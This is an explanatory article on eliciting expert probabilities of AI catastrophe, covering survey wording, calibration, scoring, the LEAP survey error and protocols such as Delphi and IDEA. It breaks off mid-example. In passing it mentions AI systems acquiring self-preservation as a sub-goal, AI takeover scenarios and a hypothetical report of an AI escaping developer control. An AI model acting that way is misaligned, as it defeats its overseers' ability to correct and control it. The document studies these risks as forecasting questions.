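# Making Expert Judgment about AI Risk Explicit: Structured Elicitation Methods and Their Results

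## Expert judgment about AI risk and what it means to make it explicit

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting judgments from people who know a subject, together with their uncertainty and their reasons. Analysts use it when they have too few past cases to rely on counts, in fields from nuclear safety to the study of terrorism. Researchers now use it to study AI catastrophe. Unless a study sets its own definition, "AI catastrophe" below means an event caused by AI in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. "Existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. In public debate, people usually reduce a judgment of this kind to one number, "p(doom)", short for probability of doom.

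Those figures differ enormously. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99% with the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, that the probability is effectively zero. Some of the spread comes from loose wording. Many experts give no time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction to one and permanent loss of power to another, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But large gaps remain when everyone answers the same question. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which a sceptical group gave 0.1% and a concerned group 25%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked 1,321 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median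 answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, which suggests that a minority gave very high estimates.

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are hard to check in the usual way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts for decades, proposed making vague predictions testable by tying them to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Harford (2026) observes that waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that all humans will die. He also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and neural-network pioneer, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Risk modellers have the same problem. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the catastrophes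 AI risk models describe have not occurred, and that waiting for them would defeat the purpose of the models.

A single probability also doesn't show how much the expert knows. Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die when you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. Asked for the probability of rolling a star, you might say 1/3, the share among the faces you have seen. But you are sure of only one star in six faces, so your firm confidence is 1/6. All three hidden faces could also have stars, so a star is plausible to the degree 4/6. Similarly, an expert who says 25% might believe they have nearly all the relevant evidence and that it weighs three to one against catastrophe, or they might have only a little evidence, in the same ratio, and know almost nothing about the rest. Lohn suggests that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is for the event and how strong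 it is against it. He concedes that the answers would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable, and that analysts have had less practice at giving them.

### Tacit judgment

Estimates of AI risk rest in large part on tacit judgment, meaning judgment whose grounds a person has not stated and may be unable to state in full. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without knowing how she does it, and may even hold a wrong theory about it. Most people can recognize a friend's face but can't describe it well enough to distinguish it from many others. Medical students learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook but still have to see patients to learn to recognize it.

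In each case, on Polanyi's account, a person relies on many particulars while attending to the whole they form. Shifting attention to the particulars, as motion studies of skilled work do, makes some of this tacit knowledge explicit. But the performance falters while the performer attends to its parts, and the list of parts is never complete, because a learner who has mastered each one must still find the knack of combining them. Polanyi nevertheless thought that taking a whole apart deepens our understanding of it, provided we then put it back together.

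An AI researcher's sense that things will go badly, or well, probably draws on papers they have read, systems they have watched at work, earlier technologies and colleagues they trust. Asking for reasons reveals some of these influences, but it may also produce reasons that played no part in the estimate, since people often explain their own decisions inaccurately. A rationale, meaning the written reasons an expert gives with an estimate, is therefore poor evidence of how the expert reached it. Rationales are still useful because other people can examine the stated reasons, whether or not those reasons produced the estimate.

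The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, describes making his own judgment explicit. For years he worried about climate change rather than AI, and he admits he avoided the subject of AI risk partly because he feared the moral duties that might follow from it. He pictures the debate in layers: the arguments that come to mind first, the usual replies to them, and the replies to those replies. When he examined his own grounds for doubt, he found that they were basically from the first layer. His main one had been that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill anybody. Writing this down showed him which of his reasons already had answers he had not considered. It did not give him a settled probability, and he says he is far too uncertain to press a position on anyone.

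### When intuition deserves trust

Some unstated judgments are very good. In 2009 two psychologists with opposite reputations tried to say which ones. Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition, Gary Klein documenting its successes among firefighters and other professionals. They expected to disagree. Instead Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions that must both hold before an intuition counts as skilled:

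- The environment is regular enough to supply valid cues, that is, stable relationships between things a person can observe and what happens next.
- The person has had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and unambiguous.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some of them could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, but at first they could not say how. Researchers asked them about specific past incidents and identified a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, which then went into a training programme. Long-range political forecasting meets neither condition. Tetlock found that highly educated specialists did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman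 and Klein attributed this to the task, arguing that large historical developments are too complex for anyone to have learned their signs.

An unprecedented catastrophe looks much more like the political case. Because it has never happened, nobody has been able to learn which present signs, if any, come before it. People who put the risk at 5% or 50% also don't find out whether they were too high or too low. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work): experts know the systems but have no track record on that question. Researchers could interview these experts as they did the nurses, and would no doubt collect cues, but they would have no equivalent of the blood test available for the nurses' cues.

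This is as much a reason to doubt confident reassurance as confident alarm. If intuition is weak evidence here, so is the feeling that AI will turn out like every other technology. We can't infer from the failure of both conditions whether the risk is large or small.

AI experts can still be useful. Kahneman and Klein write of "fractionated expertise", which means skill at some of a profession's tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. A researcher who trains AI models learns within days or weeks how a model behaves, and may well have developed sound intuitions about that. The same researcher has had no practice at predicting whether governments would react in time to a dangerous model. People are bad at noticing where their skill stops, because good and bad intuitions feel alike and confidence often reflects how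 consistent the available information is, even when that information is weak. This is one practical reason to break a large question into parts, since some of the parts may fall within somebody's competence.

### Probability, calibration and scoring

Because there is no record of AI catastrophes to count, the probability that one will happen has to be a degree of belief. Someone who says 20% expects a catastrophe about as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball from a bag of five balls.

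A conditional probability is how likely a person thinks one event is, assuming that another occurs. Such probabilities let a person build an estimate from parts. For example, Ana might think there is a 40% chance that AI systems able to act beyond human control will exist by 2050, and a 10% chance of catastrophe by then if they do. Ignoring other routes to catastrophe, her total is 0.40 × 0.10, or 4%. Ben might give only a 5% chance to such systems existing by 2050, but an 80% chance to catastrophe if they do, and his total is also 4%. A survey that asked only for the total would show them agreeing, although they disagree about both parts. If they learned that such systems existed, Ana's estimate would rise to 10% and Ben's to 80%.

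Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About one in five of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance will occur. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster may still know very little. For example, someone who gives every day the long-run average chance of rain will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

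The Brier score measures the accuracy of a single forecast. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A 20% forecast of an event that does not happen scores (0.20 − 0)² = 0.04. If the event does happen, the score is (0.20 − 1)² = 0.64. Anyone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 each time. The score is "proper", meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. A person who believes 20% and reports 20% has an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 0% or 40% instead raises the expected score to 0.20.

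Scoring is little help in judging forecasts of extinction. Take the 0.1% and 25% that Lohn quotes, and suppose the deadline passes safely. The sceptic gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and the concerned forecaster 0.0625, where lower is better. This gap overstates the evidence for the sceptic, because survival had a probability of 99.9% on one view and 75% on the other, so observing it favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.3. If extinction does occur, nobody is left to score the forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about early indicators resolve soon but may have little bearing on the long-run risk, while the questions that matter most may take decades to resolve. They add that numbers alone persuade few people, who want explanations of what the numbers mean.

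### Domain experts and superforecasters

Researchers studying AI risk mostly question domain experts and superforecasters. Domain experts are recruited for their knowledge of the subject, here usually AI or AI safety. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-run forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, credits the two groups with "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future", but neither group's knowledge fully covers the question of AI risk.

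Domain experts can claim to know how AI systems are built, how they fail and which safety techniques exist, but people with very different beliefs and knowledge fall under that label. Field surveyed 111 people with AI training or publications and found two clusters of belief, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that advanced AI systems with different final goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas. This may be because ignorance makes people complacent or because people who are already worried read the literature, and the survey results are consistent with both explanations. The sample is also thin, with a response rate of about 10% and only around ten safety researchers, most of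 them from one fellowship programme.

Superforecasters have shown good calibration on questions that have since resolved, but those questions typically ran for months or a few years, so this record does not establish skill at forecasting 2100. Superforecasters may also lack the technical knowledge that some questions require. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report doubted whether generalists could judge, for example, how much a given model's abilities would help an attacker at one step of a cyberattack. The participants also noted that few specialists know both a risk domain and AI well.

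### Four families of methods

Structured elicitation fixes the wording of the question, usually collects each expert's estimates and rationales separately before any discussion, and combines the answers by a stated rule. Argument mapping sets out the reasons for a judgment in a diagram or numbered list that shows which claims support or attack which conclusion.

Crux identification means finding the questions whose answers would change a person's view on the main question. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together under agreed rules about what evidence would change each side's view. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk with 22 participants.

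### Three tests of success

Any of these methods could be said to work in three senses. Participants may change their beliefs, which shows up as a difference between their estimates before and after. The process may expose errors, or the disagreement between people may narrow. Each of these results can happen without the others.

Suppose Ana says 2% and Ben says 30%, and both move to 15% after reading a vivid but fake report of an AI system escaping its developers' control. They now agree, but only because of false evidence. Real forecasters can also agree and be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The groups were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated AI progress.

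Now suppose Ana says 5% and Ben says 10%. Ben got his figure by multiplying the probabilities of three premises, 40% × 50% × 50%. When he writes the premises out, he notices that the last two are the same premise in different words. Removing the duplicate corrects a real error, but it doubles his estimate to 20% and widens the gap between him and Ana from 5 percentage points to 15. Finding an error may also leave an estimate unchanged. Ana could learn that a study she relied on does not exist and stay at 5% because her other reasons are sufficient.

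While the main question remains unresolved, people can identify only some kinds of error in a judgment about it. These include misread questions, false factual premises, failed short-run forecasts, and probabilities that contradict each other, such as a higher chance of extinction by 2050 than by 2100. Someone who makes none of these errors could still give an estimate that is far off.

Even whether a disagreement has narrowed depends on how you measure it. If bad news moves Ana's estimate from 5% to 10% and Ben's from 20% to 40%, both have changed their minds a good deal. The gap between them has doubled from 15 to 30 percentage points, but Ben's estimate is still four times Ana's.

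## Wording the question and choosing how experts answer it

Anyone asking experts how likely an AI catastrophe is has to choose the outcome, the threshold at which it counts, the deadline, what counts as caused by AI, any condition the experts should assume, and the scale for the answer. If the question leaves one of these open, each expert will settle it privately, and their estimates may differ for reasons unrelated to AI.

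### Outcome and threshold

Researchers have asked experts about at least five different outcomes. In its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about human extinction and, separately, about an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. In a later adversarial collaboration, it asked about existential catastrophe. The 2023 survey of AI researchers combined extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment into one outcome. An MIT study used a much lower threshold of one million deaths or a stated amount of damage. The table applies these definitions to three imagined events caused by AI.

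| Outcome in the question | A pandemic kills 15% of people in a year, and the survivors recover | AI systems take control for good but kill nobody | An attack kills two million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | No | No |
| Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No | Yes | No |
| Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No | Unclear | No |
| Death of 10% of people within five years | Yes | No | No |
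| One million deaths | Yes | No | Yes |

Definitions of catastrophe can differ in the kinds of events they count as well as in how severe an event must be. A takeover without deaths counts under a definition based on disempowerment, but not under one based on a death toll, however small. Even extinction can fall outside the 10% definition if it happens through two centuries of falling births. Converting an estimate from one definition to another therefore requires further information, and two studies that both report 5% may not agree about the risk.

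The definition also affects how far apart two groups appear to be. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave figures from the tournament in an interview by Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Domain experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For the death of 10% of people, the figures were 20% and 9%. The experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the lesser catastrophe. In absolute terms, however, the gap grew from 5 to 11 percentage points.

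Definitions can also get lost when people quote a figure. Lohn calls the concerned group's 25% a probability of existential catastrophe in one passage and a probability of extinction in another. The institute had asked about existential catastrophe, which people could survive.

Small differences in wording can matter as much as the threshold. Yarrow Bouchard, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), notes that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 69 years earlier when the question was about AI doing all "tasks" than when it was about all "occupations". One would expect the dates to be close, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. The two versions also had different instructions and lead-in questions, so the change of word may not explain the whole gap.

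### Deadline, cause and condition

A question with no deadline covers the whole future, so even a sceptic may give it a high probability. In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptical group put the chance of a set of bad outcomes from AI over the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. When the deadline was 2100, the same groups' forecasts differed by a factor of 250. But the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including a halving of the population together with a large drop in wellbeing. The longer deadline probably explains much of the near-agreement, but the figures don't show how much.

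Experts can also supply the deadline themselves. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, some respondents received a date and gave a probability, while others received a probability and gave a date. A person with consistent beliefs who says 50% by 2060 should also name 2060 as the year when the chance reaches 50%. Asking the same person both forms of the question is an easy way to check for this consistency.

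The phrase "caused by AI" is harder to define. Suppose terrorists use an AI model to design a virus that kills a billion people. Ana blames AI, because the terrorists would have failed without it. Ben blames the terrorists, and would blame AI only if a system had acted against its users' wishes. Ana and Ben could expect the same future and still give different probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Longer causal chains are even harder to classify. Karger describes one in which a war between major powers leads them to invest heavily in AI, which then makes biological weapons easier to build.

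A question writer can settle the terrorist case by stating whether misuse counts as well as loss of control. It also helps to say how to count events that fit more than one category. If a survey asks separately about AI and pandemics, respondents may count the virus under both, and their estimates of the separate risks will then add up to more than their estimate of the total risk.

Adding a condition to a question causes a different problem, because people tend to read the condition as a claim about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of deaths from COVID-19 with and without a mask mandate. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

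The same thing can happen with an AI treaty. Suppose Ana thinks a treaty would halve the risk of catastrophe, but that governments will sign one only after a serious accident. If there is no accident, she puts the risk at 2%. If there is one, she thinks the risk would be 20% without a treaty and 10% with it. She correctly answers 10% when asked for the risk given a treaty, and 2% when asked for the risk given no treaty. Anyone who subtracts these figures will conclude that she thinks treaties are dangerous. *Reciprocal Scoring* recommends asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged at first. Forecasters also give a forecast for the world as it is, and the difference between the two forecasts is their estimate of the policy's effect.

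When several of these choices change at once, it is impossible to tell which one mattered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the extinction-or-disempowerment question from the 2023 survey for an audience at Harvard. The new version had the word "unimpeded" in a parenthesis and offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in. Before the event, the audience's median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in the 2023 survey. The paper lists both changes as possible reasons for the gap, along with the self-selected audience, the different population and more than two years of AI progress. Any of these could account for a large part of it.

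### Percentages or odds

Numbers convey probabilities better than words do. Mandel and Irwin (2023) ran an experiment with 1,202 people on a scheme that gives terms such as "unlikely" fixed numerical ranges. When people saw numbers, alone or beside the words, their readings agreed more closely with the scheme and they told low probabilities from high ones more reliably than when they saw words alone. But an expert still has to choose between 1% and 0.001%, and the form of the question can greatly affect that choice.

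The best evidence comes from a public survey that the institute ran alongside its tournament. According to a write-up by the institute and Bridget Williams, the survey recruited 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, through the survey platform Prolific. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

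The institute then showed the same people ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000), and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It asked them to answer again, this time in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold drop, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million.

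The institute had changed both the scale and the examples, so the lower answers may not mean that the percentages were much too high. The examples may have lowered the answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards numbers they have just seen. When the institute removed the smallest examples in a follow-up, several people chose the smallest number that was left. Karger thinks they may be badly calibrated, or may just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Percentages may push answers up, since people seldom use any below 1%. Karger recalls Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, saying on a podcast that she was an optimist about AI and then putting the chance of extinction at about 15%.

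The experiment shows that a member of the public who says "2%" may have no firm view about whether the chance is 1 in 50 or 1 in a million. It doesn't establish which answer is closer to the truth.

Experts and superforecasters might be less affected, because many experts already have a figure in mind and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. But Karger said in September 2024 that the institute had not tried the experiment on either group, and no such test seems to have appeared since. Even a far weaker effect could matter among experts, since a hundredfold drop would turn a 3% estimate into 0.03%.

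Researchers can test question formats on rare events whose frequency they know. Karger demonstrated this on Luisa Rodriguez during the interview. She first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as roughly right. The comparison improved her estimate, though Karger cautioned that this might not happen on average. By then, a larger experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people, and some formats were producing more accurate answers than others. Full results don't appear to be out yet. For now, it seems sensible to ask each expert for both a percentage and odds, and to have them explain any conflict between the two.

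### The error in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI could do years of research in days or weeks and write novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. Participants predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the report presented as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

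The share of a panel that votes for an outcome is different from the probability of that outcome. Suppose Ana gives rapid progress a 30% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to choose it, and if it doesn't, she expects 5% to choose it anyway. Her expected share is 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 5%, or 30.5%, even though she thinks the actual share will be either 90% or 5%. The median of her forecast is 5%, because she gives that share a 70% chance.

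Her best answer is the mean, 30.5%, if the institute scores answers by squared error, and the median, 5%, if it uses absolute error. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, who published an analysis of the question in December 2025, reports that the institute used squared error. But it seems unlikely that many people worked out in the middle of a long survey that this made the mean their best answer.

Ana's mean is close to her real probability only because the two errors she expects nearly cancel out. She expects the scenario to lose 3 percentage points from panelists who fail to recognize rapid progress (0.30 × 10%) and to gain 3.5 from panelists who see it when it isn't there (0.70 × 5%). Ben gives rapid progress only a 10% chance. He expects 80% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 25% if it doesn't, so his expected share is also 30.5% (0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 25%). Both would give the same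 survey answer, although Ana thinks rapid progress is three times as likely as Ben does.

Bouchard was the first to notice the problem and compared it to an election forecast. If a candidate is forecast to win 55% of the vote, their chance of winning could be 70% or 90%. titotal then found a third quantity in a footnote to the report, which described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose a scenario. For example, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening, and expects the panel to pick it with 90% probability if it happens and 20% if it doesn't, should put the chance of the panel picking it at about 36%.

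The report itself mixes these up, and the people answering could have done the same. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, with no reminder at the end of what participants had to predict. One participant, the superforecaster David Mathers, said afterwards that he had misread it.

The institute chose this design because people in 2030 may well disagree about which scenario came true, which would leave it unable to score a plain question about progress. It can score forecasts of the panel's verdict by counting votes. Karger also argued that predicting the panel separates a forecaster's view from the eccentricities of individual panelists. For example, he said, someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still tell researchers what his peers will say. titotal accepted that some questions should be scoreable but replied that researchers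 can't use one number to separate what a person expects of AI from what they expect of the panel. Karger also thought the error didn't greatly affect the report, whose five main findings each rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal agreed that the other findings stood.

By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but it doesn't show how likely the experts thought rapid progress was, or how many of them answered a different question. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about how the panel will vote. The institute could score the added questions and use the direct one to learn what the experts believe.

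Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario included robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes, which left no option for respondents who expected less progress than that. One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covered such cases, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened.

### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The LEAP question is one attempt to reward accuracy when there will be no clear answer to score against. Reciprocal scoring is a more developed version of the idea. The organizer recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two teams that don't communicate, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions.

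This should encourage honest work if everyone expects the other team to try hard. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people can converge on without talking because each expects the others to choose it. Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions with known outcomes, assigning forecasters to groups at random. Forecasters who predicted other forecasters' answers were as accurate as those scored against real events, and both groups were more accurate than a third that had neither incentive. In a second study, skilled forecasters used the method to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

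People can also converge on an answer other than the truth. In an example from the paper, three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win only if all three give the same number. Serious modelling would lead to 500 million, a quick search to 100 million and no work to zero. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by changing their answer. The paper's solution is to include at least one forecaster who always does the work, and to make sure the others know it. But the argument also depends on forecasters expecting careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. That assumption looks false for AI risk, since participants in the adversarial collaboration spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and their estimates barely converged.

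The deeper weakness of reciprocal scoring is that it rewards people for predicting other people's answers. Suppose Ana has seen an alarming unpublished test result and now thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, but she expects the other team's median to be 2%. To win the prize she should say 2%, and the organizer won't learn what she knows. The paper's solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same result, the chance that all of them miss it is about 0.5% (0.9^50). This works for facts that people can look up, but less well for a test result that only one laboratory has seen or an unusual reading of evidence that everyone shares.

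Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless recommend the method as a supplement to ordinary scoring for questions about existential risk. It can show whether each side understands the other. It seems better to ask forecasters directly for their own opinions about AI catastrophe, and to accept that nobody can pay them for accuracy.

### One probability or several numbers

Even a well-worded question may elicit too little information if experts can answer only with a probability. Lohn extends his die example to experts by dividing their confidence into three parts that add up to 1: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). "Belief" is C, the strength of the evidence for catastrophe. "Plausibility" is C + I, which covers everything the evidence doesn't rule out. The probability is C / (C + N), which leaves out ignorance. For a single expert, it lies between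 belief and plausibility.

The table gives four of Lohn's hypothetical experts.

| Expert | C | N | I | Belief | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Concerned, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Sceptical, half ignorant | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5005 |
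| Concerned, almost total ignorance | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.25 | 0.9985 |

The experts in the last two rows have probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, like the two sides in the adversarial collaboration. They find the case for catastrophe equally strong, but disagree about how strong the case against it is and about how much they don't know. Lohn objects that nobody can tell whether the real participants thought this way, because they gave only probabilities.

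With these extra numbers, the combined result can depend heavily on how experts assign the rest of their confidence and on which rule combines their answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If they assign the rest of their confidence to ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%. If they instead assign it to catastrophe not happening, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. Lohn calls this variation an important shortcoming.

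Reporting a belief and a plausibility instead of a single probability can also leave policymakers unable to decide. Suppose a government is considering a measure that would halve the risk of AI killing all eight billion people alive. If the risk is 2%, the measure saves 80 million lives in expectation. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, it saves about 133. An adviser who reports a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7% hasn't told the government whether to pay for it. To decide by expected benefit, someone must still choose a probability, and if the experts don't, an official with less knowledge probably will. Karger argues for publishing forecasts for a related reason, which is that people who debate policy already rely on assumptions about the size of the risk and seldom state them. Lohn himself wants policymakers to keep asking for probabilities alongside his other questions.

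The decision determines how precise the probability has to be. If a measure is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.01%, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% and a concerned expert who puts it at 25% should both support it. If it is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 1%, only the concerned expert should support it, and it matters whether the sceptic's estimate reflects strong evidence of safety or very little evidence.

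## Running a structured elicitation: protocols, intervals and aggregation

A well-worded question can still get poor answers. Experts may defer to the most famous person in the room, fix on the first number they hear or give ranges that are far too narrow. An analyst who decides how to average the answers after seeing them can also change the result substantially. Elicitation protocols are sets of rules meant to prevent these problems. The best known are Delphi, IDEA, the Sheffield framework (SHELF) and Cooke's classical model. They differ mainly in how much the experts may talk to each other and how their answers are combined.

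### Four protocols

The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. In an experiment that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut US munitions output by a given amount. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, define the method by its anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and final average. Each expert fills in a questionnaire alone, so nobody has to contradict a senior colleague in public. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary, usually the median and the range containing the middle half of the answers, and may ask people outside that range for their reasons. The experts answer again and can change their minds without embarrassment. When the answers change little between rounds, the facilitator takes the mean or median of the last round.

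*A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes a protocol named for its steps: "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Experts research the question and give a private estimate, then see everyone's estimates under codenames and discuss them. Each expert then gives a second private estimate, and the analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. The discussion is meant to clarify the question and test the evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. According to *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, misunderstandings are harder to clear up in Delphi, where panelists can exchange only written reasons. IDEA is less anonymous, because people often reveal their first estimate by defending it, but keeping the second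 estimate private limits the pressure to conform.

In SHELF, the group combines the answers. Each expert privately judges how likely different values are, and the facilitator draws each judgment as a probability curve. The experts discuss their differences, then agree on the curve that a rational, impartial observer would draw after hearing the discussion. A strong argument can therefore count for more than it would in an average, and the experts can keep their own views. But the result is hard to reproduce, and Hanea and colleagues warn that groups seeking consensus are prone to overconfidence and groupthink. A panel whose estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from 0.1% to 50% might also disagree about what the observer would think.

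Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, and the experts answer them along with the questions of real interest. Everyone accepts the scoring rule in advance, so the analyst can't adjust the weights to get a preferred answer.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) strongly recommends Delphi to companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses IDEA to estimate parts of the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks.

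### Choosing and preparing the panel

Hemming and colleagues aim to recruit 10 to 20 people, because groups improve little beyond 6 to 12 members. They found that experience, publications and colleagues' recommendations are poor guides to who will estimate well. They mainly require that participants understand the questions, and then look for variety in age, background and specialism. On AI risk, recruitment probably affects the result more than any later step. Field's survey found two clusters of belief among people with AI training, and a panel drawn mostly from one cluster will report that cluster's view.

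The organizers then hold a meeting to explain the purpose, go through the questions and acknowledge that many participants will doubt the exercise. Until the discussion stage, participants must not talk to each other about the questions, though they may consult anyone else. Practice questions, on the weather or share prices for example, let people get used to the format and find out within days how well they did. Hemming and colleagues also advise holding back background material until after the first estimates, because people anchor on the figures in it, even irrelevant ones. A briefing on AI risk that opened with the 5% median from the 2023 survey of researchers would probably draw answers towards 5%.

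During the discussion, the facilitator picks contrasting answers and asks what could make the true value high or low. The facilitator also clarifies disputed terms, but should not dominate. In Delphi, the experts learn about each other's views only through the facilitator, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out, so a careless summary can mislead the whole panel.

A typical three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour, according to Lorenz and Fritz (2026) in *Scalable Delphi*. Hemming and colleagues allow two to six weeks for an IDEA exercise with up to 30 questions, after two weeks to four months of preparation.

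### Asking for a range

When the answer is a quantity, IDEA asks four questions in this order:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes people consider evidence in both directions before giving a best guess. The word "plausible" discourages limits too wide to be informative.

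Since experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose Ana is estimating how many serious AI incidents a regulator will record next year. Her best guess is 20, her range is 10 to 40, and she is 60% confident in it. To turn this into an 80% interval, the analyst stretches each side by 80/60:

- Lower end: 20 − (20 − 10) × 80/60 ≈ 6.7
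- Upper end: 20 + (40 − 20) × 80/60 ≈ 46.7

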